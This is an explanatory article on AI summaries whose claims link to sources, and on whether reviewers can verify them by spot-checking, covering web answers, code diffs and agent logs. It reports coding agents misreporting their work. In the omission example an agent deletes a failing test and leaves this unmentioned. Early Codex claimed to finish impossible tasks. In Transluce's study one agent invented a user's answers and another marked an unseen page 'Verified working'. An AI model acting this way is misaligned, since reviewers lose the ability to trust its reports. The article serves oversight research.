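# AI summaries linked to their sources: can a reviewer check them by sampling?

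## What a source-linked summary is and why it might be checkable

A source-linked summary is an AI-written summary whose statements link back to the material it condenses, such as a set of web pages, a change to a computer program, or the log of a long automated task. The links let readers check a statement they doubt against its source. A reader with only ten minutes can check a few statements and take the rest on trust.

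Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give an example of how this can go wrong. A user asks a generative search engine (a service that answers a query in its own words, with citations to web pages) about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer is three fluent sentences. The second credits Webb with "the first direct image of an exoplanet", a planet outside the solar system, and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region in the Eagle Nebula. Citations to NASA and CNN follow it. The third, on Webb's planned study of the next object to arrive from interstellar space, cites another NASA page.

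All three pages exist. The last one fully supports its sentence. The CNN page supports half of the middle sentence, the part about the Pillars of Creation. The first NASA page supports none of it. It is a press release announcing that researchers had used Webb to confirm a planet, LHS 475 b, by measuring the dip in a star's light as the planet passed in front of it. Nobody took a picture of the planet. A hurried reader could easily miss this, because the headline contains "First Exoplanet" and NASA writes further down that Webb's spectrograph captured the planet "easily and clearly".

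The claim about the image is itself ambiguous. If it means the first direct image of any exoplanet, it is false, because the Very Large Telescope in Chile took one in 2004, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). If it means Webb's first, it is true, because NASA (2022) published Webb's picture of a gas giant that September. But that picture shows a different planet and is on a different page, which the answer doesn't link to. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who knows little about the telescope, as the person asking presumably does, will struggle to see which parts of the answer lack support.

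### Why anyone wants the links

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute. At that pace, a 100,000-word log would take seven hours to read, and most people read logs more slowly than prose.

AI systems have no such limit, and the mismatch already shows in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked hundreds of firms before and after they adopted coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Programmers at these firms submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the codebase. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in the November 2026 version of the study, lines of code rose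 by 44% after adoption, pull requests by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers. AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180% but the number of actual releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks.

Reviewers can respond by reading for longer or by reading less. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the AI developer Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had risen 200% in a year, and that customers said many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". The firms in Chen and Stratton's data mostly read for longer. Woodruff had expected rubber-stamping, but conceded he was wrong after seeing that bug reports per developer had not risen significantly. So careful review of AI output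 is possible, but it takes a lot of time, and more as the output grows.

A thousand-word summary takes about four minutes to read, while the full log takes seven hours. But the summary may be wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to read the log, which takes the seven hours the summary was supposed to save. If each claim links to its source in the log, a reviewer can check claims individually instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the summary makes forty claims and a reviewer needs a minute to open a link and compare the claim with its source. Checking every claim then takes forty minutes, and checking ten takes ten. The reviewer gets some assurance about a long document in a small fraction of the time it takes to read it.

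### Claims, spans and support

A **claim** is one statement in a summary that could be right or wrong on its own. A sentence often contains more than one claim. The middle sentence about Webb contains two, one about an exoplanet and one about a nebula, so the CNN page can support one without supporting the other.

A **citation** is any marker that points from a claim to a source, whether to a whole page or to an exact passage. A **span** is an exact stretch of the source, such as a phrase, a sentence, a line of code or a log entry, and a **span link** is a citation that points to a span. Span links are quicker to check. The citations in the Webb answer lead to whole pages, so a reader has to search the NASA release for the line about the image. The release has no such line, but the reader must read all of it to be sure. With a span link, the reader would have only one sentence to judge.

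A source **supports** a claim if a reader could fairly say "according to this source" followed by the claim. Liu and colleagues gave their human judges essentially this test. Support is different from truth, since a mistaken source can support a false claim, and a true claim can cite a page that doesn't support it, as the Webb claim does when read charitably. A reviewer can follow a link to check directly whether the source supports the claim, but must judge separately whether to believe the source.

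In a **spot check**, a reviewer compares some of a summary's claims with the source and uses the results to judge the rest. **Checkability** is how likely a reviewer with limited time is to find the errors that matter. It depends on the reviewer as well as the summary, so it can't be measured by counting links.

### From footnotes to language models

Scholars have used footnotes for centuries so that sceptical colleagues can check their sources. Wikipedia made this a rule for anonymous writers. Its verifiability policy requires that sources support the statements in an article, and Liu and colleagues took the term "verifiability" from that policy.

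Language models began to cite sources when they began to answer questions with the help of a search engine. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web, save extracts from the pages it visited, and write an answer from them with references. Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022.

OpenAI originally had WebGPT give references to help the labelers whose judgements of its answers were used to train it. Labelers could not be expected to research every question from scratch. Deciding whether an extract supports a technical claim is much easier than deciding whether the claim is true, and two labelers are more likely to agree. Nakano and colleagues added that ordinary users could follow up the sources too. Two years later, *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) listed easy verification of generated text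 as a benefit of citations. But labelers are paid to compare claims with extracts and users are not, so the case for references needs more premises before it applies to users.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case for source links runs as follows.

1. The link leads to a passage that exists.
2. The passage supports the claim.
3. The reviewer opens links.
4. A reviewer who opens a link judges the claim better, or faster, than one without it.
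5. The claims that the reviewer has checked say something about the claims left unchecked.
6. Nothing important is missing from the summary.

Therefore a reviewer with limited time can check a few claims and rely on the summary as a whole.

The second premise can fail for some claims without defeating the argument, since there would be little left to check if every passage supported its claim. But these failures must be uncommon, and the reviewer must catch the ones that matter. The later premises deal with catching them.

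Each premise can fail while the other five hold. Suppose a summary of an agent's log links a claim to entry 4,812, but the log stops at entry 3,000. The reviewer has nothing to compare the claim with. This is the least serious of the failures for readers who click the link, because they can see that the entry is missing, but readers who don't click have no sign that the source is invented. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that spurious footnotes in outputs from the AI assistant Copilot were just as likely to seem plausible as errors in the main text.

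The link in the Webb answer works and leads to about as authoritative a source on a NASA telescope as there is, but the page does not support the claim.

A reviewer may also never open the links. "When I read Wikipedia, I almost never check the sources it cites," Nelson Liu, first author of the study with the Webb example, said in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023). This is fairly sensible for Wikipedia, because many other people have read the same article and some of them did check. But a new AI summary may have only one reader, and its sources go unchecked if that person does not open the links.

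Opening a link may also not be enough to check an answer. An answer can cite an hour-long video that does contain the supporting remark, but even a willing reader must scrub through the recording to find it, with no text search for spoken words. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) concludes that users of such answers have practically no chance of verifying them.

Checking one good citation at the end of an answer tells a reader very little about a different, unchecked citation in the middle. In the telescope example, a reader who opens only the last link will find full support and may reasonably feel reassured about the rest, but that reassurance is misplaced.

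Unlike the other failures, omission can happen even when every link is perfect. Suppose a coding agent's summary makes five claims, including that it wrote the function, added documentation and ran the tests, and that every test passed. Each claim links to a log entry that supports it. The log also contains an entry in which the agent deleted the only failing test. No claim mentions the deletion or links to that entry, so a reviewer could check all five claims, find them all supported, and approve the change. Nakano and colleagues saw a version of this risk in their training procedure, which rewarded the model for picking references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references were not a fair sample of the evidence.

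In practice, each premise holds for only some share of links or readers, and these shares multiply. If a reader opens the link behind an unsupported claim 10% of the time, and then notices the mismatch 80% of the time, the chance of catching the error is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Even if better passages behind the links made the reader notice every mismatch, the chance would rise only to 10%.

### Looking checkable

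A rival view is that links do some harm, because a citation can raise a reader's confidence without making anyone more likely to find an error. The reader is then worse off than with an uncited answer, which at least looks unproven. Nakano and colleagues raised this worry early on, warning that WebGPT's answers appeared more authoritative partly because of their citations, and that this could lead to overreliance, the acceptance of AI output that is wrong. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* describes citations as becoming "system 1 markers of veracity rather than invitations to scrutinise", where system 1 is psychologists' name for fast, automatic judgement.

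In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the replies. Participants trusted replies more when they had citations, even when the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. They checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 replies, just under one in ten. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time and were mostly satisfied anyway.

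That counts against the third premise, but it does not defeat the argument, because these people were asking questions and nobody had made them responsible for the answers. Links can help when checking is the task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly from documents. Those who saw the retrieved passage judged about as well as those who had the full source text, and worked faster. An explanation written by a language model also sped people up, but it made them less likely to detect errors. How a tool displays its sources seems to matter too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research in which sources made people more confident in AI answers, and other work in which people engaged more with the evidence when it was built into the display, for instance behind a dropdown button.

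Defenders of links also argue that citations help outsiders audit a system even if most users ignore them. Liu and colleagues could count the unsupported sentences in answers from four search engines because those engines cited pages, and they found many. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which at the time gave no in-line citations to test. Such audits are useful, but they come too late to help someone who has to approve a particular summary today.

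That person needs a checkable summary, but one that only looks checkable can be identical on the screen, with the same markers in the same places. Code review has the same difficulty. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a diff, the record of lines added and removed in a code change, can "look much like one that has been verified" because it is easy to approve. Its remedy is that verification must take the reviewer less effort than uncritical acceptance. That is a demanding standard, since uncritical acceptance takes one click. Managers may not notice when a team falls short of it. Woodruff observes that a firm can speed up approval by making changes easier to understand or by letting one model approve another's work, and the time to approval falls either way.

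## How a claim is tied to a passage

The first premise is the least demanding of the six, since it requires only that the link lead to a passage that exists. That depends mostly on whether a language model or ordinary software writes the link. A model can get the link wrong, as it can anything else it writes, while software that copies from the source or looks up a number in a list will at least produce a link to a real passage. Most systems use both, but divide the work differently.

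### References the model writes itself

The simplest method is to ask a model for its sources and print whatever it writes. A model that has been given no documents produces a reference the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that models without a search engine, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors. They consider these inventions relatively easy to spot, which is true if the reader checks the reference.

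Giving the model documents to cite reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a set-up that OpenAI recommends to developers, software labels each block of source text with an ID such as "block5". The model writes that ID after a claim, and software turns it into a link. The model can still write an ID that doesn't match any block, so OpenAI's sample instructions include the line "Never invent new block IDs". OpenAI also warns that unfamiliar citation formats lead to more errors, especially when the task is hard or the model has little room to reason.

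An instruction is weak protection, but a few lines of code can compare every ID with the list and reject any that isn't on it. The imaginary link to entry 4,812 of a log with 3,000 entries would fail this check. A tool that works from a fixed set of documents and still shows invented sources lacks this simple safeguard. The check doesn't catch an ID that is on the list but is the wrong one, though. If the model writes "block5" instead of "block6", the link works but leads to the wrong text.

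### Verbatim quotes

A reader who follows a link to a long document still has to find the relevant line. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model GopherCite quotes that line in its answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to write every answer as a claim in angle brackets, followed by the document's title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets. In an example about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". Software can split the answer at the brackets and show the claim and the evidence separately.

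However, models misquote. After brief training on good examples, GopherCite's quotes were verbatim only about 75% of the time. Newer models probably copy more reliably, but even a rare error means that a reader who searches the document for the quoted words won't find them. If the error is a missing "not", the quote supports a claim that the document contradicts.

Menick and colleagues prevented misquotation by constraining their model, GopherCite, as it wrote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, picking each from a range of candidates. Once GopherCite has opened a quote, the software allows only candidates that keep the quote identical to a passage in the named document. The model still chooses where the quote starts and ends.

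This guarantees only that the words are in the document. Where a quote starts can change its meaning. For example, a model could quote "the drug reduces mortality" verbatim from the sentence "There is no evidence that the drug reduces mortality". A claim can also be false even when the quote is faithful, as some of GopherCite's answers showed.

### Pointers into the source

With a numbered source, the model can cite a passage without copying it. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes the process as of late 2026. Software first splits a document into sentences. The model then writes its answer and marks which sentences support each claim, using a compact code. Software converts the code into the text of those sentences and their position in the document, so the model can't misquote them. In Anthropic's toy example, the document reads "The grass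 is green. The sky is blue." The claim that the grass is green comes back with the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20.

For PDFs, a citation gives the position only as a page number, but it still includes the quoted sentence. Developers can also divide a source into blocks themselves, which Anthropic suggests for lists and transcripts. The feature does not cover images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will cite a source, so Anthropic tells developers who extract a list of values to check that each one has a citation.

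The web search tools of OpenAI and Google return citations that look similar in the code, with start and end positions, but these positions refer to the answer, not the source. In an example from Google, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The first citation covers characters 0 to 56 of the reply, "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", and gives the address of an Al Jazeera page. It doesn't include a position on that page, so a reader has to search the whole page, as with the Webb answer.

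For an uploaded file, an OpenAI citation gives the file's ID, its name, and the place in the answer where the citation belongs, but no position in the file. Google added page numbers to its file citations in May 2026. Solovyev and Dwivedi (2026), in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*, wrote that these let developers point users "directly to the right spot". A reviewer may still have to read the whole page, which takes about two minutes if it has 500 words.

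Most interfaces don't show these differences. A small number after a sentence may refer to a web page, a file, a page of a file or a single sentence. All four satisfy the first premise, but only a link to a single sentence allows the quick check that the case for links relies on.

### Placeholders that software fills

When facts come from a table, the model can leave the values for other software to fill in. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this called SymGen. The model receives data with named fields, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Instead of writing "Portland", it writes the field name, "visitor.city", between markers. A parser, a small program that reads the markers, then replaces the name with the field's value. A reader who hovers over "Portland" in the finished text sees which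 field it came from.

The model therefore can't miscopy a value. If it names a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees the word "undefined", which makes the error obvious. In tests on biographies, obituaries and game reports, at most 4% of outputs had this error.

A subtler error is to link to the wrong field when two fields hold the same value. If a player made four steals and four assists, the number in the text can be correct while its link points to the wrong statistic. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for this error in 20 game reports, and three of them judged the references by hand. The references pointed to the right field 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. Simple text matching, in which a program searches the finished report for each value in the data and links every occurrence, got 35.40% and 46.10% right. Basketball statistics contain many repeated small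 numbers, so matching on the number alone will often pick the wrong field.

The comparison slightly favors placeholders, because text matching is about the crudest way to add links after the text is written. SymGen also needs structured data, and it guarantees only the values. A report that says Portland "cruised" to a one-point win is misleading even if every placeholder in the sentence is correct.

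### Links added after writing

Most summaries condense prose, which has no fields to fill. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used a chain of three GPT-4 prompts to summarize medical notes and link each summary to its note. The first prompt asked for a summary in plain language. The second asked the model to split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and the third asked it to match each claim to a passage in the note. The summary appears beside the note, and hovering over a claim highlights the matching passage.

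Clinicians then reviewed 159 of these links, from ten notes. They found 129 fully correct, or 81%. Another 18 had "semantic issues", meaning that the claim differed slightly in meaning from the passage. For example, the model had linked the claim "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that often but not always causes those symptoms. The remaining 12 were wrong. The 81% is well below SymGen's 99%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a SymGen reference is correct if it names the right field, while the clinicians also had to judge whether a paraphrase was fair.

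Some of the wrong links can still help a reader find errors in the summary. They arose largely because the summary itself was wrong, so no passage could have supported the claim. In one of Kambhamettu and colleagues' examples, the summary reports extra tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the link leads to a line of the note that records that the condition is stable and the current treatment should continue. A reader who compares the two will see the error. Other links were clearly at fault themselves, such as those that led to only one of two relevant sentences.

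Kambhamettu and colleagues also timed experts who checked whole summaries and proposed corrections. A typical summary had 150 words and its source 300, and each pair took 10 to 25 minutes. If those pairs averaged about 16 links, as the ten notes did, each link took 40 to 95 seconds. So the minute per claim in the earlier illustration was about right, at least for experts with dense material. But reading both texts in full takes about two minutes at the average pace for non-fiction, so links can only save time when the source is much longer than 300 words.

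### How much text a link should open

*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the size of a span matters. The question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site, and the answer is 1981. The source paragraph names the reef at the start. The date appears two sentences later, in a sentence that says "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and then lists threats to "the reef". The table gives the reading time for each size of span at 238 words a minute.

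| What the link opens | Words | Seconds | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph | 92 | 23 | The name and the date, among figures on fish species, coral loss and budgets |
| The sentence | 19 | 5 | The date and some irrelevant threats, but not which reef |
| Part of the sentence | 8 | 2 | The date, but not which reef |
| Part of the sentence, plus the clause that names the reef | At most 26 | At most 7 | The name and the date |

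The sentence is the worst unit to use here, though many systems use it. It is more than twice as long as necessary and still leaves out the subject. A reader can safely guess the subject in an article about one reef, but has to go back and look for it in an article that compares five, which takes up the time saved.

Chen and colleagues therefore ask for citations that are both concise and sufficient, and they labelled 800 examples by hand to this standard. A single whole sentence was the right citation in only 15% of the examples. In 35%, the sentence included irrelevant material, and in half of the examples the citation needed several separate segments. Everyday questions probably need several segments less often, because one of their sources was HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one place. But summaries also combine facts from different places, so a system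 that allows only one continuous span per claim will often give the reader too little evidence.

OpenAI describes line ranges as harder for a model to cite than blocks, and recommends blocks, such as a paragraph of a contract, for most systems. A sensible compromise is to open the paragraph and highlight the narrow span inside it, so that the reader sees the eight words that matter and can still find the reef's name three lines above them.

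### Which claims get a link

The first premise doesn't cover claims with no link, and models don't always put links where people want them. In Ando and Harada's *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), 402 people compared pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one needed a citation more. They favoured medical sentences over every other category, by as much as 76% to 24% against vaguely worded ones. They also chose sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time.

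All eleven language models that Ando and Harada tested chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. GPT-5 came very close to the human rate, choosing them 61.6% of the time, while Mistral Small chose them only 48.0% of the time. Models also chose sentences with people's names less often than people did, by up to a fifth, although people picked these only 51.7% of the time, barely more than chance. The best model agreed with the human choice in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. It is hard to judge how poor that result is, because only one person judged each pair and we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

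The finding about numbers matters most to a reviewer because a wrong figure looks as plausible as a right one. A reviewer can check a linked figure in seconds, so it is especially bad to leave figures unlinked.

### Agreement and causation

A passage can agree with a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. Wallat and colleagues use the example of a model that has to name the capital of Germany and has two documents. One says that the capital is Berlin, and the other says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, a reader can't tell from the output whether the model took the answer from that document or produced it from its training and then looked for a document that matched.

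Wallat and colleagues call a citation **faithful** if the document supports the claim and also helped to cause it. They call a citation **post-rationalized** if the model adds it to justify an answer it has already produced. A post-rationalized citation can still be correct, but it can also be wrong, for example if the model cites a document about nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

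The links in *Traceable Text* come after the fact by design, and Kambhamettu and colleagues call them "synthetic" for this reason. GopherCite is less clear-cut. It writes the claim before the quote, so the probability of the whole output factors into two parts:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

The documents appear in both parts, so the model may well have used the quoted passage to find its answer, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it did. Menick and colleagues say they don't try to guarantee it. A citation marker alone can't establish that a passage was used, though Google describes its file citations as showing which parts of the documents "were used to generate the answer". SymGen comes closest to ensuring that the source was used, because the value on the screen comes from the field and changes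 when the field does.

Wallat and colleagues tested how easily a citation can shift to a document other than its source, using Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The model then cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% of cases when it was a random document.

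Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that the original lacked. They measured the effect of the planted words as P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | no words planted). For documents that the model had already cited for some other claim, a loose count gave citation rates of 79% to 90% after planting, but the rate before planting was 100%, so the planted words had not increased it. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, and the effect was smaller than in the original study. The citation followed the planted words for between 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on web text. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no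 better.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. They argue that a reader who opened this citation would be reassured by the familiar wording. A hurried reader might be, but the added words leave out whom Ledger plays, and the rest of the passage is about a cartoon, so anyone who checks whether it supports the claim should conclude that it doesn't.

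The experiment therefore shows that shared wording can lead a model to cite the wrong passage. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized, since ordinary documents don't have the model's own words pasted into them. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model that cites the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

A more direct way to look for causes is to delete parts of the source and measure how the model's response changes. *ContextCite* (2024) does this with different combinations of sentences, then fits a simple linear model that weights each sentence by how much the claim depended on it. This takes 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. The method can also miss sources. If several sentences contain the same fact, deleting one of them changes nothing. If the model first writes that a man was born in 1990 and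 then that he is 34, the second claim depends on the first, and the method may not trace it back to the source. And if the model could name Berlin as the capital of Germany without the document, the method may find no source, even when the document contains that fact.

That last result is the wrong answer for a reviewer who wants to check one claim. The reviewer needs a passage that supports the claim, whether the model read it before or after writing the claim. Even a passage the model used may not support the claim, because the model can misread it.

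The difference matters for claims the reviewer does not check. Suppose a model summarises a contract mostly from its general knowledge of contracts and adds the links later. The reviewer checks its claims about ten clauses and finds them correct, because those clauses are standard. The eleventh clause sets a notice period of 45 days, but the summary gives the usual 30. The link leads to the right clause, so a reader who opens it will see the mistake, but the ten correct claims gave no reason to expect it. If the model had taken each claim from the text, those ten would have been better evidence about the eleventh.

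When the documents disagree, a model that starts with an answer and then looks for support will tend to find the passage that agrees with that answer. A reviewer who opens the link sees a passage that fully supports the claim and can't tell from it that another document contradicts the claim.

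## Summaries of code changes and agent logs that point to lines

A summary of programming work can link to lines of code or a log. These differ usefully from prose because a reviewer can often search or run them as well as read them.

### Diffs, hunks and descriptions

Software produces a diff by comparing files before and after a change, so no model can misquote it. A diff consists of **hunks**, which are contiguous blocks of added and removed lines, usually with a few unchanged lines around each block to show where it belongs. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one, so an edited line appears twice.

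A pull request also has a description, which consists of a title and some text explaining what the change does. Reviewers usually read it first. It isn't part of the program, so an error in it doesn't affect how the program runs. When a coding agent makes the change, it typically writes the description too.

Here is a small invented change to an online shop, with three hunks in three files. The unchanged lines are left out.

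```
pricing.py
@@ -10,3 +10,2 @@
-def total(items):
-    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
-    return round(subtotal * 1.2, 2)
+def order_total(items):
+    return sum(round(item.price * 1.2, 2) for item in items)

checkout.py
@@ -42,1 +42,1 @@
-    amount = pricing.total(basket)
+    amount = pricing.order_total(basket)

test_pricing.py
@@ -7,1 +7,1 @@
-    assert pricing.total([Item(0.99)]) == 1.19
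+    assert pricing.order_total([Item(0.99)]) == 1.19
```

Suppose an agent edits a function that adds up the prices in an order and adds 20% tax. The agent's summary reads: "Renamed `total` to `order_total` and updated every caller. Behaviour is unchanged. All tests pass." The summary makes four claims, and each can have a link.

| Claim | What the link opens | What would settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
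| Renamed `total` to `order_total` | The `pricing.py` hunk | Reading that hunk |
| Updated every caller | The `checkout.py` and `test_pricing.py` hunks | Searching all the code for the old name |
| Behaviour is unchanged | The `pricing.py` hunk | Running both versions on the same orders |
| All tests pass | A log line that reads "12 passed" | Reading the full test log, or running the tests again |

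Only the rename can be checked from its link alone. The two linked hunks show two callers, which are places in the code that use the function. They can't show whether a caller was forgotten, because a diff contains only the parts of the code that changed. If `invoice.py` still uses `pricing.total`, a search for the old name will find it quickly. Without that search, the shop will discover the error when it next tries to send an invoice. Even a search can miss callers, such as those in a different program.

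The claim about behaviour is false too. The old version adds tax to the whole order and rounds once, while the new version rounds the price of each item after tax. For three items at £0.99, the old total is £3.56 and the new one is £3.57. The hunk contains all the evidence, but a reviewer has to notice that the rounding has moved inside the sum. Running both versions on a few hundred past orders would reveal the difference without anyone having to notice it in the code. If every order matched, the claim would be likely but not certain, because a future order might differ.

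The tests all pass, but the only one that covers this function uses an order with a single item, for which both versions give £1.19. The log line shows that a test command ran and that twelve tests passed. A reviewer can judge whether those tests were adequate only by reading them.

So two of the four claims are false, although every link works and leads to relevant lines.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

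Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public projects. They scored how well each description fitted its change, from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task-type part measures whether the wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues counted any score below 0.61 as a high mismatch and found 406, or 1.7% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

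This is a crude measure because it doesn't compare claims with lines of code. The shop summary would probably score well, because it mentions tests and a test file did change. Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand. Of the requests it flagged, 74% were real mismatches, and it caught 55% of all the real mismatches. Correcting for both errors would raise the 1.7% to about 2.4%. But they had picked the 600 to cover the range of agents, tasks and scores, so the true rate could be quite different.

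They also sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of these, the main problem was that the description claimed changes that were not in the code, which they call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text.

Links to diff hunks should help most with phantom changes, which a description claims but the agent never made. These changes have no hunk, so an agent that must link every claimed change has to either leave the claim unlinked or link it to something unrelated. A reviewer can spot either in seconds. Links don't help a reviewer find changes that the description leaves out.

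Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a high mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, so it is weak evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject them. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents together, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% and 82%, which narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to 20.

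Some of the mismatched requests were probably just unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer would reject an empty change whatever its description. The mismatched requests also drew slightly fewer comments, though one would expect more if reviewers were challenging false claims. The association between mismatch and acceptance still held after controlling for the agent, task type and size of the change, but Gong and colleagues don't claim it is causal.

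Mismatched requests that were accepted took an average of 55.8 hours from submission to merging, compared with 16.0 hours for other accepted requests. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but this is elapsed time, and people may not have been working for most of it. It is more worrying for a reviewer that maintainers accepted 115 of the 406 mismatched requests.

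### Codex and its terminal log

When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, it presented citations as a way for users to check the agent's work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the agent's standing instructions, which define two citation formats. One gives a file path and a range of lines. The other gives the ID of a chunk of terminal output (the text that commands print as they run) and a range of lines within that chunk. Codex is told to cite files for code changes and terminal output for tests, so "All tests pass" should come with a link to the test output.

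The model writes the line numbers itself, under the instruction "Ensure that the line numbers are correct". OpenAI's launch material contains no mention of software that checks them. The check that works for block IDs would also be easy to add here, because the software that runs the agent already has the files and terminal output.

The file format also cannot point to a removed line. In the shop example, a link for the rename would open the new definition of `order_total`, and the reader would have to check the diff, which Codex displays separately, to see the old name.

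A bigger limitation for teams is that the instructions put citations in the agent's final response, "not the body of the PR message". The person who assigned the task gets the links, but a colleague who later reviews the pull request sees a description without them. That colleague knows less about the work and probably needs the links more.

A pass in a test log means little if the agent edits the code afterwards. The instructions address this weakness by requiring Codex to run any checks listed in a project's instruction file after it has made all its changes.

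OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that early versions of Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as editing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then trained the model in deliberately difficult environments, for example with key files missing, and penalised it for reports that didn't match its actions. On a set of synthetic tasks of this kind, the share of cases in which it correctly admitted that it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%. OpenAI still told users that it was essential to review all the agent's code manually.

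### False reports in real sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, looks for similar behaviour in real coding sessions. A language model read the record of each session, listed what the agent had told the user, and compared each claim with the record. If the agent said that the tests passed but the model found no test run, the model treated the claim as unsupported. A second model then tried to argue against every verdict of severe overselling, meaning a seriously misleading report of success.

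Counting only severe cases, Transluce found overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff's work. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agent and for what, so neither figure should be taken as a general rate.

In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions about design decisions, but the tool for asking them was broken and every answer came back blank. The agent invented answers, such as "Keep both versions", and saved them to a file as the user's decisions. The user was baffled about where they had come from. If each decision had linked to the user's reply, a reviewer who checked any one of them would have found a blank and discovered the problem.

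A link to the log would have helped less in a case that Transluce classed as borderline. A user complained that a link called "Memories" was missing from their dashboard. The agent found that the code had never gone live and deployed it. When it then requested the dashboard page, the server redirected it to a sign-in screen. The agent still reported the link's presence in the sidebar under "Verified working". A citation to the log could have shown that the deployment succeeded, which makes the claim likely, but the agent had never seen the page. The user could check the claim by looking at the sidebar.

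### Judgements about whole transcripts

Researchers who test AI agents have more to read, because they may want to know what went wrong across hundreds of logs. Transluce's Docent is a tool for this. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes reports that cite the runs behind each claim.

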